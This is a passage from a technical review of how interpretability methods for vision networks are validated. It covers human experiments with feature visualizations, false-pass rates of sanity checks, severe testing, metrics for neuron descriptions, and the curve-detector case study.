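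*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) tests a method for finding bias without bias labels on three standard datasets where the bias is known. One of them, Waterbirds, shows water birds and land birds against backgrounds that usually match the type of bird. Suppressing the suspicious concepts substantially raised accuracy for the group on which the network had done worst, both on Waterbirds and on a dataset of celebrities' faces. Unlike a recognizable picture of the concepts, this improvement is evidence that they affected the network's decisions.

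Concept directions can produce false passes too. Researchers often find them by training a simple classifier, or probe, to tell from a network's activations whether an image contains the concept. *Probing the Probes* compares ordinary probes with ones deliberately trained on correlated features, and shows that a probe can be highly accurate while relying mostly on things that accompany the concept. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a "cow" probe's direction represents cows, for the same reason that a unit whose visualization shows a realistic cow may not detect cows.

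*UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, comes closest to making the pasture table a routine procedure. For each suspected cue, it takes the examples that contain the cue but whose correct label is not the one associated with it, and measures how often the classifier gives the associated label. It then compares this rate with the rate for examples without the cue. In the pasture example, this would mean measuring how often the network reports a cow in photographs of grass without cows, and how often it does so when there is no grass. If the first rate is significantly higher, the program tests the cue further on edited examples that it generates. The initial screening needs some examples in which the cue and the label disagree, so it would fail if every photograph of grass in the data contained a cow.

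None of these experiments measured path similarity for a network with a planted correlation, although the parts of such a study exist. Researchers could train one network on cows that all stand on grass and another on cows with varied backgrounds. They could confirm the difference with a test like the one Adebayo and colleagues used, adding grass to other photographs and counting how often each network reported a cow. They would then visualize both "cow" units with the standard recipe and with the more natural methods, score the images for path similarity, and show them to people who had not heard about the grass. If both networks' images scored well and people could not tell which network would fail on a cow in the desert, the study would demonstrate the false pass that Geirhos and colleagues imagined.

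## Whether visualizations help people predict a unit's response

A visualization could fail the path-similarity check and still help a person understand a unit, or pass the check and help nobody. To measure usefulness directly, researchers show people visualizations of a unit and ask which of two new images activates it more. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

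U = P(correct | with explanation) − P(correct | without explanation)

The second term matters because people can sometimes choose correctly without any explanation. The review also proposes a similar measure of whether explanations help people repair a model's errors, but the experiments in this section measured only prediction and description.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues introduced the task for hidden units in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Each participant in the standard version saw nine images that strongly activated a channel of Inception-V1 and nine that produced its lowest activations. These reference images were either dataset examples or feature visualizations made with the 2017 recipe, which can minimize activation as well as maximize it. Two new photographs from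 ImageNet's 50,000-image validation set appeared between them. One was among the roughly 100 that activated the channel most, and the other was among the 20 that activated it least. The participant chose one, rated their confidence and then learned the answer.

In the first experiment, 10 people who knew about convolutional networks saw 45 channels. The second experiment used 80 channels and had 23 participants, 13 of whom did not know about these networks. It also tested whether fewer reference images would be enough.

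| Experiment and reference images | Feature visualizations | Dataset examples |
|---|---|---|
| First: nine strong, nine weak | 82% | 92% |
| Second: nine strong, nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second: one strong | 64% | 73% |

In the first experiment, participants who saw no reference images performed close to chance, so the visualizations raised accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points. This is good evidence that the visualizations contain information about hidden units. But the dataset examples, which Borowski and colleagues included as a simple baseline, helped more. Participants also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and felt more confident with the dataset examples than with the visualizations.

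The second experiment found no significant difference between experts and other people. In the first, participants were only slightly more accurate on channels the researchers had picked because their visualizations looked interpretable than on randomly chosen ones. This makes it less likely that visualizations seem useful only because researchers publish the best ones.

Dataset examples may have an unfair advantage in this test, because the two new images are also photographs with extreme activations, and a participant may notice that one of them resembles the examples. Borowski and colleagues argue that the test should use natural images because people mostly want to explain how units respond to them. That is reasonable if the aim is to find the more useful explanation. But the result doesn't establish that dataset examples are better at showing which part of a photograph activates the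 channel, since participants could answer without knowing that.

Results also varied widely between channels, which the averages don't show. For one channel, only four of the ten participants chose correctly with visualizations, but nine did with dataset examples. For another, the numbers were reversed. Some successes were hard to explain, and Borowski and colleagues write that "we are often surprised that participants identified the correct image".

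### Covering part of a photograph

Proponents of feature visualization had claimed that it separates the causes of a unit's activation from things that merely accompany them. The original task hardly tests this. If a unit responds to grass and its visualization shows a cow on grass, a participant who wrongly concludes that the unit detects cows will still correctly choose a photograph of a cow in a pasture over one of an airplane.

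In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues asked people to predict the effect of an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square of uniform colour over a different region. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. Because both copies show the same scene, participants need to know which part of it matters to the unit, not just recognize its subject.

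Five groups of 50 crowd workers each saw a different kind of reference image, or none. Two of the researchers also took the test as experts who knew the task well.

| Reference images | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 67% | 69% |
| Dataset examples | 67% | 73% |
| Both | 67% | 68% |
| Dataset examples, blurred except for the most important region | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

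The paper's abstract gives 68 percent for feature visualizations. Depending on which figure is used, the visualizations improved accuracy by only 7 or 8 percentage points over no reference images, and they did not help significantly more than dataset examples. If the visualizations isolate what causes a unit to respond, this helped participants little.

People did better than chance without references because some regions are more likely to matter whatever the unit detects. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered gives 63 percent accuracy, as does always choosing the copy whose square covers the region with less contrast, such as a patch of sky. Neither rule uses any information about the unit, yet both were within 4 points of the accuracy of people who saw visualizations.

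The experiment doesn't rule out a small causal advantage. Given the margins of error that Zimmermann and colleagues report, feature visualizations could be about 5 points better or worse than dataset examples. The task may also have been too hard to reveal a difference. Even the blurred examples, which pointed participants to the most important region in each reference photograph, raised accuracy only to 66 percent. Participants did better when the two squares differed more in their effect on the unit, which suggests that many pairs were too similar.

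The size of the covering square also limits which causes the test can reveal. Each side measured 90 pixels, so the square would cover about 16 percent of a 224 by 224 pixel image. That is enough to hide an animal's head, but if a unit responds to grass anywhere in a picture of a pasture, no single square will remove the cause. The task is therefore better suited to a localized feature, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, than to a spurious background.

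### Larger models and less extreme photographs

These two studies used only Inception-V1. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the original task with nine networks to find out whether larger models or larger training sets produce units that people understand better. A larger model might help because it has more units, so it might not have to use one unit for several unrelated features. More training data might also help, since other work had found that networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

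The networks ranged from GoogLeNet (also called Inception-V1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images collected from the web. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 of these responses passed all the quality checks.

No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. With dataset examples, people predicted correctly around 80 percent of the time on average, with little difference between networks. Feature visualizations helped less than dataset examples for every network, and they tended to help less for networks that classified images more accurately. Dataset examples showed no such trend, so the decline may come from the visualization method, which researchers had developed mostly on GoogLeNet, rather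 than from the units themselves. For each network, the 2023 study adjusted the number of steps and the term that makes the images varied, but it couldn't redesign the whole method.

Visualizations of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples were significantly more useful than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, though still less useful than dataset examples. This is evidence that changing a network can make its visualizations more informative. But the training doesn't make them trustworthy in general, because Geirhos and colleagues could still tamper with the visualizations of such a network.

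The most important result for everyday use is that accuracy fell sharply even when the researchers replaced the most extreme photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. They did this for two of the networks, then repeated it with photographs from the 95th and 85th percentiles, keeping the reference images the same. They tested feature visualizations in this harder version on only one of the two networks, and accuracy with them fell close to chance.

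A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than nearly all others do. If people can't use the visualization to recognize such a photograph, they have learned about only a very small part of the unit's behaviour. The units that were easiest with extreme photographs were not reliably easy with less extreme ones, so a high score in the original task is a poor measure of how well a person understands a unit overall.

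Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether this change was unfair. A unit might have one group of very strong activations for one subject and a separate group of weaker ones for another, in which case the references would show the wrong subject. They found a single smooth distribution of activations and concluded that the photographs probably belonged to the same kind of behaviour. That conclusion isn't certain, because the unit that responds to snow at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones could also have a smooth distribution if the two ranges overlap. But if a unit's weaker activations do concern a different subject, a picture of its maximum leaves out part of what the unit does, so the objection that the change was unfair does little to defend the visualizations.

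### Choosing by elimination

A participant can choose correctly in the original task by working out what the unit does not respond to. If all the weakly activating references show corn and one of the new photographs also shows corn, the other photograph must be the answer. Several participants in Borowski and colleagues' study reported using the weak references this way.

Colin, Goetschalckx, Serre and Oliver measured this effect in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, which contain little or no information about what the unit detects. If the task measured only understanding of the unit, accuracy should have fallen to 50 percent. Accuracy was 60.0 percent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

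The new baselines affect comparisons between networks. The 2023 study reported 83 percent for ResNet-50 and 80 percent for the transformer, but ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and the transformer is 27 points above its own, so the order reverses. The reversal isn't certain, because the uncertainty in the two baselines alone is about 3 points. Still, a difference of 3 points between networks may have nothing to do with how well people understand their units.

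Elimination could also explain part of the advantage of dataset examples over visualizations. The weak references are photographs in one condition and synthetic images in the other, and it is easier to match one photograph to another. But elimination can't explain the whole advantage, because dataset examples still led by 9 points when Borowski and colleagues showed a single strong reference and no weak ones.

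### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Two papers from 2026 avoid the problem by not asking people to choose between images. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, introduced a task in which people predict where a feature will be active in a new photograph. *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a longer account of the same line of work, adds a task in which people describe the feature in their own words.

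Both papers study features found by sparse autoencoders rather than single units. In the longer paper, participants saw a visualization made with MACO and nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, with heatmaps showing where it was active in each. They then either clicked where they expected the feature in a new photograph or wrote a description. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people, covering about 500 to 1,300 features for each of six vision transformers.

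To score a click, Colin and colleagues ranked all the pixels of the new photograph's heatmap. If p is the percentile rank of the clicked pixel and m is that of the heatmap's average value, the score is

s = 0.5 · p/m, if p < m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

For example, if the average value is at the 70th percentile and the click lands on the 85th, the score is 0.75. The paper treats 0.5 as chance, but random clicks would average 0.5 only if m were 0.5. With m at 0.7, they would average 0.40. Features confined to a small area tend to have a higher m, so the scoring slightly disadvantages them.

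The table gives the median click score, multiplied by 100, and two results from the description task. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

| Network | Training | Click score | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
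| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The last four are foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets for many tasks. People found their features harder to locate and describe than those of ViT-B, a classifier of about the same size. Performance on three vision tasks was not correlated with interpretability. This fits the 2023 finding that progress in computer vision has not made networks easier to understand, but the comparison at similar size includes only one classifier. The smaller classifier, ViT-S, had almost the same click score as CLIP and DINOv3.

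Networks whose features were active in small, well-defined areas had higher scores (Spearman's ρ = 0.91 for clicks). Scores were also higher for networks that group objects into broad categories much as people do, a result that Colin and colleagues report in the shorter paper too. These correlations are suggestive at best, because there were only six networks and there are many candidate explanations.

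Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, which had the lowest click scores and the least agreement. A researcher who feels sure of what a feature means after looking at visualizations and dataset examples may be overconfident too.

These experiments don't show how much the feature visualizations contributed, because every participant also saw photographs and heatmaps. The heatmaps show where the feature is active in similar images, so participants may have relied mostly on them. Participants were also asked where the feature was in a new photograph, not whether it was there. Someone who can point to it might still fail to predict that another photograph will not activate it.

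### Automated judges

Experiments with people are too expensive to cover a whole network. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data so that others could develop programs that predict people's scores. In their own first attempts, neither how localized a unit's activations were nor how rarely it became active was reliably related to how well people understood the unit.

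Later work had more success by keeping the same task but replacing the human participants. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* describes a 2024 measure by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel that uses the visual similarity between pairs of images instead of human judgments. Its scores correlate with people's, and the differences it finds between networks come mainly from a minority of units that are very hard to interpret. An average over a few dozen units could easily miss most of them. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) had already moved from human experiments to simulated ones to validate a computed index of interpretability.

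*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) computes, among other things, how clearly a set of example images shares a theme, and its user studies compare such measures with people's perception. However, a clear theme may not be what activates the unit. For example, nine photographs of cows in pastures share a clear theme even if the unit responds only to the grass.

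Automated scoring of written descriptions, as in Heap and colleagues' experiment with random networks, is already common for language models. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that Delphi, a system from the research group EleutherAI, made such scoring about 150 times cheaper. But *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found shortcuts in the structure of the evaluation data that can inflate the scores. This resembles the problem of elimination in the experiments with people. A program that imitates human answers in the original task would presumably have that problem too.

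### Agreement with the path-similarity check

The original task and the path-similarity check both favour dataset examples over standard feature visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that people may learn less from visualizations because the network processes them differently from photographs. This is plausible, but the agreement between the two results is weak evidence for it. Dataset examples pass the check by definition, so they were certain to do better on it. The check also used last-layer units, while the experiments with people used hidden units.

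The two kinds of image differed greatly in path similarity, but there was no measurable difference in how well they helped people predict the effect of covering part of a photograph. That task depends more than the others on knowing what causes a unit's response. Either natural processing contributes little to causal understanding, or people couldn't use what the images with higher path similarity contained.

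For the newer methods, the comparison between path similarity and usefulness to people is mostly indirect. Accentuated photographs scored higher than ordinary ones on path similarity and were slightly more useful to people than dataset examples, but the two tests used different units and settings. Inside the network, MACO's images were closer to photographs than standard visualizations were, and they also helped people more. VITAL's images helped people even more, but its developers did not test their path similarity. On this evidence, the ranking by path similarity agrees with the ranking by usefulness to people, except in the 2021 covering task.

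Nobody appears to have measured both path similarity and human accuracy for the same visualizations. The data from 2023 would make this fairly easy, since they include the images participants saw and the answers they gave. Hidden units have no class label, so researchers would have to compare each visualization with the photographs that most activate its unit. They could then see whether people did better on units whose visualizations had higher path similarity.

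### How people can succeed despite the theorems

Geirhos and colleagues proved that a visualization can't guarantee a correct prediction, even of whether a new image brings a unit closer to its maximum or its minimum activation. Yet people in the original task often answered an easier version of this question correctly. Their success is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that every prediction rule fails on at least one unit.

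The earlier example of two units with the same visualization shows how both can be true. One unit responds mostly to cows and a little to grass, and the other mostly to grass and a little to cows. Suppose a participant sees a cow on grass and chooses whichever photograph has a cow in it.

| Choice | Cow unit | Grass unit | Participant is right about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass or empty beach | 1.0 or 0 | 1.0 or 0 | Both units |
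| Cow on sand or empty pasture | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.1 or 0.9 | The cow unit only |

Like the first pair, the pairs in the original task come from the two ends of a unit's range, where units with the same visualization often agree. Such units can differ much more on images in between. This may partly explain why accuracy fell when the photographs were less extreme, although those photographs may also have shown the feature less clearly.

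Geirhos and colleagues add that an observer who does better than chance on one function will do worse than chance on another. This is true of the pair of functions in the proof, but successes and failures needn't balance out in real networks, because training may produce many more units of one kind than of the other. Borowski and colleagues chose most of their channels at random, and people did much better than chance on average, so misleading visualizations can't have been the norm for extreme photographs in Inception-V1.

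However, average accuracy can hide failures on individual units. In the covering task, participants did clearly worse than chance on one of the 18 units. Scores for a unit usually differed little between the kinds of reference image, so the mistake may have come from people's assumptions about which parts of a picture matter rather than from the visualization.

These experiments could miss rarer failures. The 2023 study tested about 84 units in each network. Even if none of 84 randomly chosen units had a seriously misleading visualization, the true share could be as high as 3.5 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). In GoogLeNet, that would be about 250 units. The limit applies only to units from ordinary training. If someone has altered a unit to give it a false visualization, as Geirhos and colleagues did, people's success with other units is no reason to trust that visualization.

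## How much one passed check, or several, should raise confidence

A misleading explanation can pass any of the checks described so far, so how much a pass should raise confidence in a method depends mainly on how often unreliable methods also pass. Similarly, a negative result on a medical test is reassuring only if the test would probably have detected the disease.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that we have 100 visualization methods, of which 50 are reliable. If we know nothing else about them, our confidence in any one of them is 50 percent. We run a check that all the reliable methods and 60 percent of the unreliable ones pass. Of the 80 methods that pass, 50 are reliable and 30 are not, so a pass raises our confidence to 62.5 percent. The 20 that fail are all unreliable, so a failure lowers it to 0.

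This is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(reliable | pass) = P(pass | reliable) · P(reliable) / P(pass)

With these numbers, it gives 1 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625.

We then give the 80 survivors a different check of the same quality. If the two checks are independent, unreliable methods that passed the first are no more likely than other unreliable methods to pass the second. All 50 reliable methods and 18 of the 30 unreliable ones pass, which raises our confidence to 50/68, or about 74 percent. If the new check only repeats the old one, all 30 unreliable methods pass again and our confidence stays at 62.5 percent.

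| Checks passed | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|
| One that 60% of unreliable methods pass | 62.5% |
| The same one twice | 62.5% |
| Two independent ones of that quality | 73.5% |
| Six independent ones of that quality | 95.5% |
| One that 5% of unreliable methods pass | 95.2% |
| One that all unreliable methods pass | 50% |

A single demanding check raises confidence about as much as six independent weak ones. Independence is hard to achieve because different checks often miss the same errors. Suppose that out of 100 methods, 50 are reliable, 20 ignore the network, and 30 add incidental content such as the grass under a cow. A randomization test might reject all of the 20 and none of the 30. Passing it would raise our confidence in a method from 50 to 62.5 percent, and more randomization tests would not raise it further, while one test with edited photographs could reject the remaining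 30.

The last row of the table applies to methods that optimize what a check measures. If the developers of every unreliable method have tuned it until it passes, a pass leaves our confidence at 50 percent. Tuning can also be less deliberate. If a team tries five versions of an unreliable method, each with an independent 60 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99 percent. If the team then reports only a version that passed, that pass should barely raise our confidence.

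A failure rules a method out only if reliable methods never fail. If 10 percent of them did, a pass would raise our confidence to 60 percent and a failure would lower it to 20 percent. This is more realistic, because a good saliency method can fail a randomization test when the comparison ignores the signs of its scores. Our confidence after a check also depends on how common reliable methods are. If only one method in ten were reliable, passing the original check would raise our confidence from 10 to about 16 percent.

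Nobody appears to have measured these rates for the path-similarity check, so we can't calculate how much confidence a pass on it deserves.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has a similar account of scientific evidence, in which a claim is well supported only if it has passed a severe test, one that would very probably have exposed an error in the claim if there was one (Mayo, 2004). A check that 60 percent of unreliable methods pass would expose an unreliable method only 40 percent of the time, so it is not severe. A pass still has some weight under Bayes' rule, but under Mayo's account it would be poor evidence that the method is reliable.

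The two approaches agree that passing a check should not raise confidence in a method if every unreliable method also passes it. Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, sets a minimum requirement: a conjecture has not passed a severe test if little or nothing was done that would have refuted it. Such a check does not meet this requirement, however technical it looks.

Severity measures how well someone has tested a claim, not how probable the claim is. *Highly probable vs highly probed* (2013) points out that severity can be very low for both a hypothesis and its denial, whereas their probabilities must add up to 1. Before anyone has tested a new visualization method, for example, neither "it is reliable" nor "it is unreliable" has passed a severe test. Severity is useful here because it doesn't depend on the share of visualization methods that are reliable, which nobody knows. The 50 percent in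 the example was only a convenient guess. But someone deciding whether to rely on a method still needs some idea of how likely it is to be right.

Mayo's dispute with Bayesian statisticians bears on the case of the five versions. Many Bayesians measure evidence by the Bayes factor, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Mayo (2025) objects that this ratio does not depend on how often a procedure would lead to errors, for example when researchers keep collecting data until they like the result. Her opponents accept that the ratio has this property. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen and Sprenger, 2023) argues that severity still matters to Bayesians, because a test of a specific, risky prediction can be expected to provide more evidence.

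Describing the result of a sanity check fully removes much of the problem. "This version passed" and "the best of five versions passed" are different results, and unreliable methods produce the first 60 percent of the time and the second 99 percent of the time. It is a mistake to measure a false-pass rate on untuned methods and then apply it to a tuned one.

### Measuring a false-pass rate

To measure how often flawed explanations pass, researchers need explanations they know are flawed. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, produced them by altering correct ones. They studied the metrics that researchers use to grade a unit's written description, such as "dog". A metric compares the unit's activations for a set of inputs with labels showing which inputs fit the description.

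Their introductory example has six pictures of animals: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active for the dogs and the cat, so the correct description is "pet". Recall is the share of the activating pictures that fit the description. Precision is the share of the fitting pictures that activate the unit. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one.

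| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the correct description is "pet", recall scores "animal" just as high, though it is too broad, and precision scores "dog" and "cat" just as high, though they are too narrow. Only IoU scores "pet" highest.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks for metrics. The missing-labels test randomly removes about half of a correct description's labels to simulate a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, to simulate one that is too broad. The score should fall in both cases. They rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1. To pass, a metric had to fall by more than 0.001 for more than 90 percent of units in every version of the tests.

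They ran the tests on real units in eight settings, covering image and language models. They also simulated ideal units that matched a concept perfectly and were active on from about half of the inputs to one in 10,000. The table shows how often some of the metrics missed the flaw in real units.

| Metric | Missed removed labels | Missed added labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.3% | 100% | Failed |
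| Precision | 54.3% | 0.2% | Failed |
| Accuracy | 76.2% | 29.6% | Failed |
| AUC | 5.0% | 40.8% | Failed |
| IoU | 6.4% | 0.2% | Passed |
| Pearson correlation | 0.6% | 0.1% | Passed |

These are false-pass rates like the 60 percent in the worked example, except that each concerns a single kind of flaw. The distinction matters because recall, for example, detects nearly every description that is too narrow but none that is too broad. Of the 18 metrics, 11 failed at least one test and two gave inconclusive results. The five that passed were Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the closely related F1-score, and AUPRC, which summarizes precision and recall over a range of thresholds.

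Most of the failures occur because many units are inactive for nearly all inputs. Suppose a unit is active on one input in 1,000 and a description matches it exactly. Doubling the number of labeled inputs adds one wrong label per 1,000 inputs, so accuracy falls only from 100 to 99.9 percent. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5, because half of the labeled inputs don't activate the unit. For units active on more than a tenth of inputs, every metric except recall passed the simulated extra-labels test.

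The choice of inputs can also make a metric fail a check. Pearson correlation passed when the inputs were a fair sample, but failed when half of them came from the 0.2 percent that activated the unit most. Studies of language models often sample this way to save money. Such sampling makes the correlation more like recall, because it leaves out most of the inputs on which an overly broad description would be wrong.

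High accuracy in the experiments where people chose the more activating of two photographs is weak evidence that they know how selective a unit is. Oikarinen and colleagues classify the 2023 version of this task as approximately AUC, the probability that a random activating input ranks above a random non-activating one. AUC often fails to detect that a description is too broad.

Oikarinen and colleagues then tested whether passing is a sign of quality. They used units whose correct descriptions they knew, mostly from final layers, and measured how consistently each metric scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect score. The five metrics that passed averaged between 0.81 and 0.88. Each did better than every metric that had failed, but only narrowly in the closest case, where the worst passing metric scored 0.814 and the best failing one 0.809. The researchers also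 warn that hidden units may differ systematically from the units they used.

Cosine similarity passed both tests, but it has a serious flaw that neither revealed. Adding a constant to a unit's activations makes no real difference to the unit, since the next layer can compensate for it. Yet when Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of a set of units, cosine similarity's performance fell from 99 to 1 percent according to the paper's text, or from 90 to 4 percent according to its table. No other metric changed. The paper therefore states that passing the tests "does not guarantee that the metric is a good metric".

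The tests also reveal less about spurious correlations than the paper suggests. Oikarinen and colleagues treat these correlations as overly broad descriptions, which the extra-labels test covers. But that test adds labels to random inputs, most of which don't activate the unit, so the errors are easy to find. It doesn't cover concepts that always occur together, such as cows and grass in the earlier example, because their labels would be identical.

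### Seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors

The most thorough attempt to combine different kinds of evidence about a hidden unit is in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which describes ten units in Inception-V1 that seem to detect curves and gives seven arguments for this interpretation. The units are in an early layer called mixed3b, and each responds to curves in a different orientation.

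| Evidence | Result | Error it argues against |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | They always show curves | Curves merely accompany what activates the unit |
| Dataset examples | The strongest contain clear curves, and weaker ones less perfect curves | The visualizations are unrelated to the unit's response to photographs |
| Synthetic curves | Simple drawings of curves activate the unit strongly | The unit needs something else that photographs of curves contain |
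| Rotated photographs | As one unit's activation falls, that of the next unit rises | The units detect different things, not one shape at different angles |
| Weights | Earlier detectors of similar curves excite the unit, and detectors of opposing curves inhibit it | The unit responds to curves for some unrelated reason |
| Downstream use | Later units for circles, spirals and 3D curvature use it as an input | The network makes no use of the response to curves |
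| Hand-built circuit | Weights set by hand produce similar activations | The explanation of the weights leaves out something essential |

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiments on the units' behavior in detail, mostly for a unit called 3b:379. This unit's visualizations showed curves even when the researchers added a term that rewarded variety, so it is unlikely to respond about equally to several unrelated things. But Cammarata and colleagues acknowledge that it could still behave quite differently at lower activations.

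Among random photographs from every level of activation, those that activated the unit weakly had curves that were too flat or turned slightly from the unit's preferred orientation. Those with activations near zero mostly had straight lines or no arcs. Curves turned by more than 45 degrees inhibited the unit most strongly.

Many of the photographs that activated the unit most showed clocks, so someone who looked only at these might have concluded that it detected clocks. To find out which part of a photograph mattered, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied the activations in the previous layer by the weights connecting them to the unit, which gave exactly how much each earlier unit contributed. They then made a feature visualization of the combination, and it showed curves. This is useful evidence, but it is not independent of the first argument because both rely on feature visualization.

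The synthetic curves are better evidence against the clock explanation, because a drawing of a bare arc contains no clock. Some drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The response hardly depended on color or on whether the shape was filled in.

Cammarata and colleagues also tested whether the unit responded to any shape with edges in the right direction. They drew angles and gradually rounded them into arcs, and the activation rose as the shapes became rounder. But in the same experiments, barely visible changes to a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

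### What the seven arguments leave open

The evidence is weakest for low activations. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing their activations. His labels matched the activations well for strong activations, but many photographs that activated the unit weakly seemed to contain no curve. To estimate how much each activation level matters, the researchers multiplied it by its frequency. By this measure, clear and imperfect curves accounted for only 55 percent of the unit's total activation.

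The researchers attribute the rest to labeling errors and noise, and in many of these photographs the visualized inputs did reveal faint curves. This may well be right, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. If a photograph without a visible curve activates the unit and the researchers conclude that it contains a hidden one, the photograph can't count against the hypothesis. A more severe test would have been to have a second person label the same photographs, together with others that didn't activate the unit.

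The visualizations also contain small lines at right angles to the curve, which Cammarata and colleagues call combing. One of several proposed explanations is that many curves in photographs have such lines, for example wheel spokes and the marks around the edge of a clock. If so, the curve detectors themselves contain a spurious correlation. The visualizations show that the detectors prefer these lines but not why, and the researchers found no clear favorite among the explanations.

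*Zoom In* acknowledges that the seven arguments do not rule out a second, rare kind of input that activates the units. The researchers found no sign of one in the weights, but they did not understand what many of the smaller weights do. The hand-built circuit can't settle this either, because *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared it with the real units on synthetic curves, which would not reveal a response to anything else.

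Cammarata and colleagues write that "If every perspective shows the same story, it's unlikely we're missing something big." That depends on how independent the perspectives are. With the invented numbers from before, passing seven independent checks would raise our confidence from 50 to 97 percent. If the checks overlapped so much that they were equivalent to four independent ones, it would rise to 89 percent. The synthetic curves and the weights are the most convincing pair, because an error in one check, such as a badly chosen set of drawings or a misreading of the weights, can't affect the result of the other.

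### Generalizing from a hand-picked case

The researchers chose curve detectors partly because they are easy to study. A program can draw curves in any orientation, and the units are close enough to the input that researchers can trace all their connections back to the pixels. Even so, the work took months instead of the week they expected.

Units in deeper layers are harder to check. *Zoom In* suggests testing a unit that seems to detect dogs' heads by using a 3D model to produce heads at different angles, but it acknowledges that such tests take much more effort for abstract features. Other units, such as the one that responds to both cats and cars, have no single description. The researchers also found that the next layer spreads the information from one car detector over several units that mainly detect dogs.

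A quick interpretation of a unit can be wrong. One unit in the layer after the curve detectors appeared to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded, confusingly, at two other angles. Dataset examples showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Cammarata and colleagues therefore prefer to call it a detector of tilted circles, and say that such descriptions are partly a matter of judgment.

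They nevertheless argue that visualizations and dataset examples together are usually strong evidence, noting that they understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance. But they chose these units because the units already seemed clear, so it is not surprising that closer study confirmed the first impression. To measure how often first impressions are wrong, researchers would have to pick units at random, write down an interpretation of each, and then study each one closely.

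The curve detectors may also be unusually common across networks. The team found similar units in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, but calls its evidence that networks share features anecdotal.

### Ranking tests by what they miss

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) ranks tests of sparse autoencoder features by how much causal evidence they provide and lists what each leaves unknown. The main experiments used a small artificial network that compresses 32 known features into eight numbers and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained sparse autoencoders to recover these features from the eight numbers.

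Researchers usually count a feature as recovered if one of the autoencoder's patterns points in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.90). Bal then presented each feature by itself and recorded whether the matching pattern ever became active.

In the better of two autoencoders, all 22 features passed the cosine test. For two of them the matching pattern was never active, although the similarities were 0.9997 and 0.9998. In the worse autoencoder, 18 of the 22 features passed, and three of those had patterns that were never active. (The abstract's figure of 77 percent comes from an earlier run and counts all 22 matches, including those that failed the cosine test.)

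People often confuse the share of passes that are wrong with the false-pass rate, which is the share of bad patterns that pass. The cosine test passed all 22 of the better autoencoder's patterns. Twenty were active, so 91 percent of the passes were correct in this respect, but both inactive patterns also passed, so the false-pass rate was 100 percent. The test added no information because it rejected nothing, and most passes were correct only because most of the patterns were good to begin with.

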